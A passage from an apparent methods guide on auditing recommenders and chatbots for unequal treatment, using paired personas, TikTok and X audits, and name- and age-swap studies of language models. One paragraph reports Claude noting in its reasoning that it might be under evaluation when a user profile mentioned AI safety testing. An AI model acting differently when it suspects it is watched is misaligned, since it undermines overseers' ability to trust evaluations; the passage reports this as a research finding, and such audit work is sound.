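A complete log also lets readers calculate a result in more than one way, and the choice of calculation can reverse the result. Over the same ten hours on TikTok, the minor interested in beauty received 169 ads among 651 videos, and the matching adult received 246 ads among 1,088 videos. The adult saw more ads, but ads made up a larger share of the minor's feed (26% against 23%). The adult's videos were shorter on average, so the adult saw more of them in the same time. Since both calculations are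 legitimate, it is better to choose one before seeing the data.

Some accounts will be lost, and the report should give the losses for each condition (each version of the signal). The abstract of the X paper gives the planned number of accounts, 1,120. According to an appendix, X's verification checks at registration stopped many of them, and only 826 ran.

| Condition | Planned accounts | Accounts that ran |
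|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 280 | 219 |
| Changed location | 280 | 191 |
| Changed age | 280 | 209 |
| Changed gender | 280 | 207 |

The researchers found no significant difference between conditions in how many days accounts stayed active, but they tested only the 826 accounts that ran. They argue that failures at registration can only shrink the sample, because all the accounts of one persona in one condition follow identical instructions and are interchangeable. This argument is mostly convincing, since the accounts aren't volunteers who might get discouraged and drop out. But the changed-location condition lost 89 accounts and the baseline lost 61, and differences at least this large among the four groups would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If X rejected accounts because of their names or connections, the same features might also influence what it recommends to the accounts that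 ran.

Auditors should also report any whole pairs they drop. Solarova and colleagues ran a fourth pair, focused on politics, but left it out of the analysis. Both accounts ended up in narrow streams of AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the researchers and their software to label.

### Scripted behaviour and behaviour chosen by a language model

Yan and Wu's accounts followed a simple script that fixed which channels to search for and how many videos to watch. Anyone can read and repeat such a script, and it guarantees that two accounts follow the same rule. But a script can't respond sensibly to content its author didn't foresee, which makes up most of a feed.

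Solarova et al. and Pecher et al. dealt with this by using a language model to classify the videos and a fixed rule to determine the account's actions. If GPT-4.1 classified a video as matching the account's interest, the account watched, liked and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on. In Pecher et al.'s tests, the model identified the subject correctly for 95–98% of videos, depending on the subject. Many videos had little or no description, so the researchers also gave the model a transcript of the soundtrack, which improved its classification of subject by about 2% and of stance by about 6%.

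The X researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, decide how each persona responded to posts. Each persona combined an age, gender, race, education and home city, drawn from US population data, with one of nine political groups defined by the Pew Research Center, such as "Populist Right" or "Progressive Left". For every post in the feed, the model received the persona's description and the post, and chose to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. This meant the researchers didn't have to write a rule for every subject that might come up in the weeks after an election, which would have been close to impossible.

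Using a language model doesn't by itself make an account behave like a person. These accounts opened the replies to 57% of posts but followed an author only 13 times in 243,259 decisions. The model handled each post as a separate request, with no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't track whether it was reacting to at least one post in five, as instructed. This hardly mattered, because it reacted so often.

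For a paired comparison, consistency matters more than realism. The accounts reacted to 63.7% of posts in the baseline condition and to between 62.5% and 62.9% in the others, so they behaved almost the same whatever the signal. The researchers argue that the model's quirks then cancel out, as long as they affect both sides' results by the same amount. They might not, because an account that opens thousands of reply threads gives X an unusual amount of information about its interests, and X might then rely less on the declared age than it would for a quieter user. The comparison would still be fair to both accounts, but its result would apply to very few real users.

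For the bank's feed, a fixed rule that uses a language model as a classifier would probably be enough. The persona's interest is simple (borrowing money), and a reader could check the rule in a minute. Letting a model choose the persona's behaviour is more useful when the persona needs opinions on many subjects that nobody can list in advance.

### Advertising to minors and adults on TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict traits such as a person's interests. The Act defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote. Much of the advertising on TikTok falls outside this definition because a brand pays a creator to praise a product in an ordinary video, or promotes itself on its own account, and pays TikTok nothing. Solarova and colleagues asked whether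 minors receive profiled advertising of this kind.

They ran the audit in December 2025 with accounts that connected from Germany. They analysed three pairs, one each for beauty, fitness and gaming. Over ten days the six accounts received 7,095 videos, and the researchers' software classified 1,346 of them as ads. Formal ads are those that TikTok is paid to show. Disclosed ads carry the label that creators are supposed to add to commercial content, and undisclosed ads are commercial videos without it. The table shows how many ads of each type matched the account's interest.

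| Type of ad | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 4 of 28 (14%) | 109 of 515 (21%) |
| Disclosed | 13 of 14 (93%) | 35 of 38 (92%) |
| Undisclosed | 204 of 223 (91%) | 415 of 528 (79%) |

Some ads would match an account's interest by coincidence, so Solarova and colleagues calculated a profiling effect, which is the share of an account's ads that match its interest, minus the share of ads on that subject shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests. For example, 19% of the formal ads shown to the adult account interested in fitness were about fitness. For the other two adult accounts the share was 9%, so the profiling effect was about 10 percentage points.

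The paper's headline result is that profiling of minors through disclosed and undisclosed ads, here called creator ads, was "5–8 times stronger than for adult formal advertising". The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison changes both the user's age and the type of ad. The next table separates the two effects, with all figures in percentage points.

| Interest | Minors, creator ads | Adults, creator ads | Adults, formal ads |
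|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Fitness | 84 | 67 | 10 |
| Gaming | 93 | 87 | 14 |

On creator ads alone, the effects for minors were 1.1 to 1.4 times those for adults. Among adults, the effects on creator ads were roughly four to six times those on formal ads, so most of the headline gap comes from the type of ad. Solarova and colleagues had a legal reason for their comparison. The Act permits profiled formal advertising to adults, and they wanted to show that minors receive more closely targeted ads. But the data don't show that TikTok targets children much more aggressively than adults, though a reader could easily take "5–8 times" to mean that.

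Even the smaller gap between minors and adults is fragile. The adult account interested in beauty received 81 undisclosed ads about fitness, perhaps because its feed had drifted into a related subject. Those ads lower the beauty adult's effect. They also lower the fitness adult's effect, because they raise the share of fitness ads among the other adults. Removing them raises both adult effects above 90 points, higher than those of the matching minors. There is no good reason to exclude these ads from the real analysis, but removing them shows that one account's drift can reverse the comparison in two of the three pairs. This is the risk of having a single account in each group. The paper's significance tests don't reveal it, because they treat every ad as an independent observation.

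The contrast between formal ads and creator ads is much better supported, since it is very large and appears in all three adult accounts. The recommender may treat creator ads like any other video, and a feed full of gaming videos will include some that promote games. TikTok could therefore produce effects of this size without considering whether a video is commercial. The paper gives the subjects of the ads but not of the other videos, so readers can't check whether the ads matched the accounts' interests more closely than the other videos did. Its legal argument holds either way, because minors receive closely matched advertising that the Act doesn't cover.

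Solarova and colleagues also conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with the Act, because they found no evidence of profiling in the 28 formal ads shown to minors. The fitness account received none of these ads, the beauty account 21 and the gaming account 7. Three of the gaming account's 7 ads were about gaming, compared with 2 of the beauty account's 21. Their table marks this difference as statistically significant at the 5% level, although they rightly say that the numbers are too small for a reliable conclusion. The sample is also too small to show that profiling was absent. Four matches in 28 ads would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 33%, and the adults' 21% is well inside that range.

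The audit gives better evidence about the quantity of formal advertising. Formal ads made up 1% of the videos shown to minors and 11% of those shown to adults. In the fitness pair, the minor's account received none, while the adult's received 301. In the beauty pair, however, the minor's account received 21 and the adult's received 6, so the pattern may not hold for every interest.

### Age, gender and location on X

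The audit of X was larger. The researchers planned 80 accounts for each of the 14 personas, 20 with the original profile and 20 each with a changed location, age or gender. Some registrations failed, which left an average of about 15 accounts in each group of 20. The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account was supposed to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time in the For You feed and half in the Following feed.

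The researchers first compared the two feeds across all the accounts. The middle column of this table shows the share of each kind of post in the Following feed, and the last column shows how much more or less common that kind was in the For You feed, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% (9 to 20) |
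| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% (16 to 32) |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (−15 to 2) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32% (24 to 42) |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% (14 to 70) |
| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3% (−6 to 17) |

These are relative changes, so the 39% increase takes toxic posts from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. The effects also differed widely between users. Toxic posts were 80% more common in the For You feed for left-leaning personas, with no significant change for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts became more common for both groups, by 22% and 24%. Left-leaning posts became 17% less common for right-leaning personas and hardly changed for left-leaning ones. The comparison between the two political groups is based on eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, a small sample regardless of how many accounts each persona has.

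These results don't show that X responds to a user's age, gender or location, because the left-leaning and right-leaning personas behaved differently. To test this, the researchers compared accounts that had the same persona but signaled a different age, gender or location. Their outcome was the share of a given kind of post in the For You feed minus its share in the Following feed, for each account and day. If 6% of posts in an account's For You feed were toxic and 4% in its Following feed were, the outcome was 2 percentage points.

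The researchers began with the pooled effect, the effect of a signal averaged over all personas. Three signals and six kinds of post gave 18 estimates, of which two were statistically significant at the 5% level. Declaring an older age increased the outcome for toxic posts by 0.8 points, and a more urban location reduced the outcome for polarising posts by 1.6 points. But 18 tests will produce about one false alarm on average. Neither result remained significant after the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results.

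A pooled effect near zero can mean that X ignores the signal, or that the signal raises exposure for some personas and lowers it for others. The researchers also counted every move to an older age bracket as one step, whether from the twenties to the thirties or from the twenties to over 65. If exposure to some kind of post peaks in middle age, the effects of these steps could partly cancel out.

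To look for effects that differ between personas, the researchers estimated each signal's effect on each persona separately. For each of the six kinds of post, they then used an F-test, which assesses many estimates together, to test the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. All six tests rejected that hypothesis, and the results remained significant after correction. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the effects are not uniform, but the tests could also reject the hypothesis if a signal added two points for every persona. The pooled effects are near zero, which makes a sizeable uniform effect unlikely and the interpretation plausible, but a direct test of whether the personas' effects are equal would have been more convincing.

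The individual estimates are weaker evidence. There were 252 of them (14 personas, three signals and six kinds of post), and 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 or so that chance alone would produce. However, the estimates are not independent. A post can be political, right-leaning and polarising at once, so one unusual account affects several outcomes. The researchers also compared each persona's three changed conditions with the same baseline group of about 15 accounts, so an unusual baseline would distort all three comparisons.

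The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and warn against interpreting any single estimate by itself, which seems right. The results are a good reason to retest the few largest effects using new accounts with the same personas, but they are not enough to conclude that X treats any kind of user worse because of age, gender or location. The accounts were also all new, and X may rely more on profile details for a new user than for someone with years of history.

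### Varying political behaviour instead of a signal

Many of the best-known audits of recommenders vary what the accounts do and keep their profiles the same. In one of the largest, published in 2023, Haroon and colleagues gave 100,000 YouTube sock puppets watch histories with different political leanings. The recommendations tended to match each puppet's politics. Using so many accounts makes the averages very precise, but the audit can't show how YouTube responds to attributes other than watch history, because the researchers varied only the history.

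Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) report on 323 audit experiments in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 US presidential race*. As Pecher and colleagues summarise it, TikTok pushed users towards right-leaning content even when their accounts began with left-leaning videos, and left-leaning users saw more content from the opposing side than right-leaning users did. Videos attacking the opposing party accounted for most of the imbalance.

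A finding like this shows that people who behave in these two ways receive feeds that are unbalanced to different degrees. That matters for what voters see, but it doesn't establish that TikTok favours a party. Right-leaning creators may have made more videos that autumn, or videos that held everyone's attention for longer, and a recommender that only maximised viewing time would then have promoted them to both groups. Swapping the behaviour of two accounts can't separate these explanations, because it also changes the stock of videos that suits each account.

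Pecher and colleagues' results suggest that an audit's findings depend heavily on when it is run. In September 2025, their accounts seeded with videos from one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, with no significant difference between left and right. In January 2026, the four accounts seeded with videos from both sides received mostly left-leaning videos, the opposite of the imbalance in 2024. The supply of popular videos had certainly changed in the meantime, and TikTok might also have changed its system.

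Yan and Wu held the supply of comments constant by sending their left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, along with five accounts that had no history, to the same 65 election videos and recording the comments beneath them. The same comments were available to every account, so any systematic difference between the groups had to come from TikTok's use of their histories. The top ten comments were almost the same for every account, but for more than a quarter of the videos, their order differed clearly more between groups of accounts than within them.

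It is harder to say whether the reordering favoured each account's own side. The reordering was strongest under videos whose comments came mostly from one side, which left few opposing comments to move up. Only five videos had both strong reordering and a reasonable mix of opinions, all from the public-affairs broadcaster C-SPAN. Under some of them, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top than left-leaning accounts did. Left-leaning comments showed no consistent pattern, and under one video right-leaning accounts saw more of them in fourth place than left-leaning accounts did.

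## Building persona pairs for a chatbot

A chatbot can treat users differently from their first message, because most of its information about them arrives as text. This text may include the message itself, the earlier conversation and notes that the company's software adds before the user types anything. An auditor who can write this text can create a persona in minutes, without weeks of watching and liking content. The wording is hard to get right because an identity cue, the piece of text or account data that indicates who the user is, nearly always carries other information as well.

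### How a chatbot learns who is asking

The simplest cue is an explicit statement in the message, such as "I am 60 years old". The auditor changes only the age between the two messages. But few people state their age before asking about a loan, so the chatbot may treat the statement as a request to take age into account.

A chatbot with a memory feature can draw on a note about the user's age saved in an earlier conversation. To vary this note, the auditor gives each persona its own account and has it mention its age once, well before the test. An auditor with access to a programming interface can instead write the note into the system prompt, the text that the company's software places before the conversation. The instructions around the note can then affect the results. For example, ChatGPT's Custom Instructions feature lets users describe themselves, and *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*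 (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the description came with a warning to the model that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests. An audit that copies the description but omits the warning may find effects that ChatGPT's users would never experience.

The system prompt can also contain account details that the user never typed. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude with different user identities in 2026 and found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives the model the email address on the user's account. An auditor can easily vary the address, but it usually contains a name and may reveal an employer. Claude Code left the address out when a script ran it, so the researchers had to put it back. An auditor who hadn't read the full prompt would have tested a cue that never reached the model.

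A name is as easy to swap as a number, but a chatbot can infer more about the user from it. Lisa was the most popular name for American girls through most of the 1960s and Ashley in the early 1990s, so swapping one for the other changes the user's likely age. Names also suggest gender, ethnicity and class. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives the Chilean example of María Quispe, a name that signals both ethnicity and social status. An auditor can match names on age, gender and race, except for the attribute being tested, but class is harder to match because few name lists record it.

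Dialect and writing style are the hardest cues to isolate, because they change the request itself. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined a set of tweets in African American English that earlier researchers had used to test language models. Paid workers had rewritten each tweet in "standard" English. As instructed, they had also corrected punctuation and removed emoticons. They had often removed swear words too, although they had been told to keep them. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the rewrite. Toxic prompts tend to produce toxic replies, so a model could respond differently to the two versions without reacting to dialect.

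Harvey and colleagues would rather have speakers of each dialect write the requests. If that costs too much, they suggest Multi-VALUE, a program that rewrites standard English using rules linguists have documented, with native speakers checking the results. They advise against rewriting with a language model, because language models exaggerate dialects.

The researchers tested the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts in standard English and five other dialects. To see how formality affected the results, they also prepared versions of each prompt without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors. Rufus gave worse answers to prompts in the other dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. When asked "is this jacket machine washable?", it gave the care instructions, but when asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it offered links to other jackets.

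An earlier conversation can hint at a user's background without stating it. Auditors can take real conversations from datasets whose contributors reported their age, gender and race, and place one before the test question. The question stays the same, but the conversations also differ in topic and length, which could affect the answer. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem in one of its two datasets by choosing conversations that people from different groups had begun with the same message.

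### The same persona with different cues

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues to test whether an auditor could use whichever is most convenient. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were an earlier conversation by a real person and one by a language model imitating a real person. The researchers used ten personas, each defined by a gender, a race or an age, and five versions of every cue for each persona, such as five names or five conversations. When they varied names and conversations, they kept the other two attributes constant.

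They put 1,666 questions to seven models from 2024 and early 2025: two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and GPT-4o mini. The questions came from four datasets:

- questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, politics and what salary to ask for
- medical claims to judge true or false
- Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly
- requests to write about political issues

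With three answers to each prompt, the experiment produced about 10.5 million responses.

The small differences between personas that interest an auditor depended heavily on the cue. The answers produced by different cues were still highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96, but much of that agreement probably comes from the questions. A false medical claim is false whoever asks about it, so most answers will match under any cue.

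Weeber and colleagues treated the first dataset as five separate tasks, for a total of eight. Testing three attributes on each task gave 24 comparisons per cue. An explicit statement in the user's message produced significant differences between personas in 20 of the 24, a real conversation in 9, and a name in the system prompt in only 1. An auditor who used only names in the system prompt would therefore have reported almost equal treatment, while one who used only explicit statements would have reported unequal treatment in most comparisons.

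The differences between groups also depended on the cue. Models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older personas, and told them to seek medical care over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the cue stated their age explicitly. Black personas often received higher scores than White ones when the cue was an earlier conversation, but explicit statements reversed this on the Reddit posts and the political writing. Real conversations produced significant differences in nine comparisons. Another cue produced exactly the same set of differences in only two of them, and it was a different cue each time.

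The count of nine calls for some caution because all the answers for one persona with this cue followed just five conversations, and Weeber and colleagues did not control what those conversations were about. The significance test treated each answer as a separate observation, so a single conversation on an unusual subject could have produced a significant result. This weakens the case for using real conversations as the standard for judging other cues, but it doesn't explain the gap between 20 and 1, because names and explicit statements don't involve a prior conversation.

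Tonneau and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in a study that included dialect. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and the more recent GPT-5.2, and measured how far a cue moved each answer from the one the model gave without any cue. The choice of cue mattered more than the user's race. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, compared with 0.66 when the race was the same but the type of cue differed.

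In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one pair of race cues gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other White users. Gender cues also gave clearly opposite results in eight of the nine combinations. The direction found with a single cue differed from the direction found with the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

Cues differ in their effects partly because models don't always infer the user's race from them. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, 9% to 36% from names, depending on the name list, and less than 2% from an earlier conversation. Cues also change the prompt's text in ways unrelated to race. OLMo 2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers to those prompts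 showed the largest dialect gaps of the three models, and it seems to have reacted to the wording itself. These gaps would still affect speakers of the dialect, but an auditor who attributed them to race would be wrong about the cause.

One cue is therefore not enough to support a claim about a group. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users give and reporting each result and the range, because an average could hide an effect that reverses between cues. They also recommend a cue audit beforehand to check how often the model infers the attribute from each cue and what else the cue changes. Abeliuk and colleagues are less concerned about names that signal several attributes at once, because real names do too. They would report the response to the whole combination of attributes and add other cues when testing one attribute. Either approach works, provided the report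 doesn't describe an effect of the name Lakisha as an effect of race alone.

The best main cue depends on the product. People rarely state their age to a general chatbot, so Weeber and colleagues warn that explicit statements of age may exaggerate personalisation. A bank, however, already holds the customer's date of birth and may well supply it to its assistant, so an age in the customer profile is probably the most realistic cue for the loan audit.

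### Replaying real requests with different names

In the largest published test of this kind, Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied "first-person fairness", which is fairness to the person using the chatbot rather than to someone it is assessing, such as a job applicant. They chose names as the cue because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. They used 30 common American first names to test for gender differences, and 40 names for each combination of race and gender to test for racial differences.

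The procedure can serve as a template for other audits:

1. Take the first message of a stored chat, and discard it if it reveals the user's name, gender or race.
2. Generate one reply with a female name stored in the user's profile and another with a male name.
3. Replace the name with a placeholder wherever it appears in a reply.
4. Show both replies to a judge, the language model GPT-4o, without revealing which user received which. Ask whether giving the first to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither.
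5. Ask again with the replies in the opposite order, and combine the two results.
6. Subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

The subtraction removes differences due to chance. One message in the study asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the user was named Anthony, and each kind about half the time when the user was named Ashley. In a random pair of replies, Ashley would get education and Anthony engineering about 47.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.95), and the reverse would happen about 2.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.05). If the judge called every such pair harmful, the score would be 45% (47.5% − 2.5%). If both names produced an even split, each mismatch would occur 25% of the time and the score would be zero.

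Few messages came close to that. The researchers sorted about a third of chats into 66 tasks in nine domains, such as employment and travel. For GPT-4o mini, the study's main model, the average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was a fraction of 1% in every domain. Rates were highest for open-ended writing, especially stories, and the oldest of the six models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had the highest rate. Across 100,000 chats, the quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. Style differed slightly. The judge found simpler explanations in the reply to the female name in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

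The figures for gender are more trustworthy than those for race. On a sample of about 50 pairs of replies, the judge's ratings for gender correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating. For the racial comparisons, the correlations were 0.75 (Asian and White names), 0.67 (Black and White) and 0.34 (Hispanic and White).

These low rates don't show that ChatGPT treats men and women almost identically. Only one of Weeber and colleagues' 24 comparisons gave a significant result, which suggests that a stored name is a weak cue. The OpenAI researchers point out that groups also differ in how they write and what they write about, which a name swap can't capture. And because the researchers measured harmful stereotypes, they could miss an assistant that tells one user about the advantages of a loan and another about the risks. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis of private chats, but the researchers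 also used two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, and published the system messages needed to imitate ChatGPT's profile feature.

Later researchers have extended the approach to other cues, languages and outcomes, including the exact salary a chatbot recommends. Abeliuk and colleagues paired requests for advice in Spanish with Chilean names that signalled high or low social status. Most differences were small, but in advice about employment, GPT-4o mini used a more positive tone with high-status names, by about half a standard deviation. Qwen 2.5 was more positive towards low-status names, and a newer model, Qwen 3.6, showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers did not correct for the number of domains, models and measures they tested, so the opposite results for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 are suggestive at best.

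### When the user is somebody in particular

Name swaps usually treat a name as a sign of a group, but a model may also recognise an individual. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude 280 identities through Claude Code's account email, working folder and memory file. The identities were 70 famous people in AI, 70 invented employees of the same organisations, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the public. The invented employees and the invented members of the public had the same names, so comparing them shows the effect of the employer. Comparing the famous people in AI with their invented colleagues shows the effect of a recognised name.

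The researchers paired each identity with the same 100 or so items per task, all unrelated to who was asking. In one task, Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average with famous AI figures than with members of the public. The drop was smaller with invented colleagues of those figures. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the drop was 5 points. The researchers stress that this result reflects only how models respond to her name, not her conduct.

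They then tested her identity on 24 models. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence with her than with two ordinary users, and for 16 the drop was significant after correction for multiple tests. But they had picked her because her effect was one of the largest on Claude. In a repeat of the whole experiment on another model, GLM-5.2, her overall effect ranked only 45th of the 280.

These effects are small, and none of the tasks involved loans, but an auditor still has reason to check that invented names don't belong to anyone well known and that email addresses don't suggest an interesting employer. The effects also mean that an audit of ordinary invented customers can't show how the bank's assistant would treat a financial journalist or someone writing from the regulator's address.

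Describing a person's job instead of naming them is risky because it can make a chatbot more likely to consider that it is being evaluated. When an invented user's profile mentioned work on testing AI systems for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence also fell. But in up to 48% of responses for some identities, Claude mentioned in its reasoning that this might be an evaluation, compared with 1.5% in the main experiment.

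### A persona pair for the loan audit

A good pair for the loan example could use this customer profile, supplied in whatever form the bank's software uses:

"The customer is **33** years old, rents a flat, has worked as a bookkeeper for eight years, earns $45,000 a year and has no other debts."

The second profile is identical except that 60 replaces 33. Both customers send the same message: "I'm thinking of borrowing $8,000 over three years to replace my car. Is this loan a good idea?"

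Every detail has to be plausible at both ages. Someone of 33 or 60 could have spent eight years in the same job, and both would finish repaying a three-year loan before the usual retirement age, so the assistant has no obvious reason to raise retirement with only one of them. The customer gives no name, because a name would also suggest gender and ethnicity. The customer asks for a judgement without hinting at hope or fear, and doesn't ask for advice suited to their age.

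Here is the same comparison done badly. The younger customer writes, "Hi! I'm Ashley, 33, a software developer. Could this loan get me into a new car?" The older one writes, "My name is Lisa. I am 60 and work part-time as a cleaner. I need to replace my car but I'm worried about debt. Is this loan safe for someone my age?" These messages may sound more like real people, but they differ in job, probable income, tone and worry about debt as well as age. Lisa also asks for advice based on her age. A large gap between the replies would not show that age caused it.

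Even the good pair isn't perfectly matched, because the same facts can mean different things at different ages. Renting a flat on $45,000 is ordinary at 33, but at 60 it may suggest that the customer has little saved for retirement. No single profile avoids this, so the auditor can write several, including one for a homeowner and one for someone with a higher income, and check whether the chatbot's answers differ by age in all of them.

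The auditor also needs other cues for the same ages. One version could omit the age and give only a name, Ashley or Lisa. Another could precede the question with a conversation on a subject that suits both ages. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend testing cues in combination as well as alone, which here means four customers: Ashley at 33, Ashley at 60, Lisa at 33 and Lisa at 60. The assistant is responding to the stated age if both customers aged 60 hear more about risks, and to the name if both Lisas do.

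Their other design principles are to keep the information in the request identical, use cues that occur naturally, imitate real conversations and choose in advance several aspects of the reply to measure. The first two often conflict, since real 33-year-olds and 60-year-olds don't phrase their questions identically. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this and ask researchers to say which of the two they prioritised. In the loan pair, identical information takes priority because the pair is meant to isolate the effect of age.

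### Running the conversations

Each test should begin in a fresh session so that earlier conversations don't affect the results. Harvey and colleagues created a new Amazon account for their audit of Rufus and cleared the chat history after every prompt. If a chatbot saves notes about users, clearing the chat may not delete them, so the auditor should also check the notes and switch memory off unless memory is the cue being tested. Other parts of the prompt can change without warning. Zhong and colleagues fixed both the version of Claude Code and the date it reported to the model, since otherwise they could have mistaken the effect of a software update for a difference between users.

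One reply per customer is rarely enough, because most chatbots vary their answers. Weeber and colleagues collected three answers to each prompt, while Harvey and colleagues collected one, after finding that Rufus consistently repeated its answers. An auditor can run a short trial to see how much the answers vary and choose the number of repetitions accordingly. Some of the runs should be same-persona controls. Varying the sentence that carries the cue ("The customer is 60 years old", "The customer's age is 60") also keeps the result from depending on one phrase.

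The auditor should send the requests in random order, for the same reason that auditors run paired recommender accounts in parallel. Order also matters when a language model compares the replies. GPT-4o tended to favour an answer because of its position, so Eloundou and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders.

A single question tests only the assistant's first reply, and customers usually ask more before they sign. A multi-turn script fixes the follow-up messages in advance, so each must make sense after any reply. For the loan, the second message could be "What would I pay each month?" and the third "Is there anything else I should know before I sign?" Leaving the late fee out of the first reply matters less if the assistant mentions it to both customers by the third reply than if it never tells the 33-year-old.

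The two conversations will diverge as the chatbot's replies differ. This is useful for measuring what each customer has learned by the end, but makes it hard to tell where a difference arose. The auditor can find out by writing the assistant's earlier replies into the history, so that both customers reach the last question after exactly the same conversation. Zhong and colleagues did something similar in one of their tasks. They inserted a ready-made exchange as if Claude had just taken part in it, then asked Claude to grade the answer it had supposedly given. Editing the history normally requires a programming interface, since consumer apps rarely let users change the chatbot's replies.

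## Measuring how far two users' content differs

After the conversations, the auditor has two sets of answers and needs a number for the difference between them. Several measures exist, and they can give very different impressions of the same answers. Take one answer to each loan customer, each containing five of the ten true statements:

- The 33-year-old hears about the low first-year rate, the fast payout, the option to skip a payment, the possible rate rise and the late fee.
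- The 60-year-old hears about the low first-year rate, free early repayment, the possible rate rise, the interest on skipped payments and the total cost.

### Shares, overlaps and distances

The simplest measure is the share of items in a category:

share = items in the category / all items

Risks make up 2 of the 5 statements for the 33-year-old (40%) and 3 of 5 for the 60-year-old (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points. This measure is easy to understand, but it ignores which items fill the category. If the only risk one customer heard about was the late fee and the only one the other heard about was the total cost, the shares would be equal, although the total cost probably matters much more to the decision.

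The Jaccard index measures the overlap of two sets:

J(A, B) = items in both sets / items in at least one set

The two answers share two of the eight statements they contain between them, so J is 2/8, or 0.25. J ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Here it shows that the customers heard mostly different things, which a 20-point gap doesn't suggest. It doesn't show which customer was better informed, and it ignores order and repetition.

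With many items per user, an auditor can compare whole distributions. Suppose the bank's video feed gives the 33-year-old 60% loan offers, 30% saving tips and 10% debt warnings, while the 60-year-old gets 40%, 30% and 30%. If p and q are the two users' shares of each category, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2

so a fifth of one feed would have to change category to match the other. Researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each distribution with their average, m:

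JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here it is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is harder to explain to a bank. Both measures treat every pair of categories as equally different, so replacing loan offers with saving tips counts the same as replacing them with debt warnings.

If questions have right answers, the auditor can compare accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. If one customer receives 45 correct answers to 50 questions and another receives 40, accuracy is 90% for the first and 80% for the second. In the loan example, accuracy does not reveal any difference because every statement is true, so it is 100% for both customers.

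An auditor can also train a classifier to predict which persona received a text, then test it on texts that weren't used in training. If it gets 45 of 60 right, its accuracy is 75%, where 50% would be chance. The best possible accuracy is ½ + ½TV, so no method could identify the recipient of a single video in the example above more than 60% of the time. A classifier can find differences that the auditor never thought to list. But it may succeed because of a trivial difference, such as the phrase "at your age", and a weak classifier may miss real differences.

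Some audits measure the similarity of whole texts. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the auditor calculates the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings are much longer lists. The measure doesn't require sorting content into categories, but it mixes differences in tone with differences in substance. Two long answers will usually score as almost identical if the only difference is that one omits a risk.

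### Scoring the loan answers against a fact inventory

To find omissions with any of these measures, an auditor needs a list of what an answer could have contained. This list, called a fact inventory, is fixed in advance and consists of the true statements relevant to the question. The auditor records which of them each answer includes.

The list should come from the loan's terms, not the assistant's answers, because an auditor working from the answers will miss any risk that the assistant omits for every user. Each entry should contain one fact and a rule for what counts as mentioning it. For example, "the rate is variable" could count as a warning that the rate can rise, while "terms apply" could not. It also helps to record false statements separately and note anything outside the list, such as a remark about retirement.

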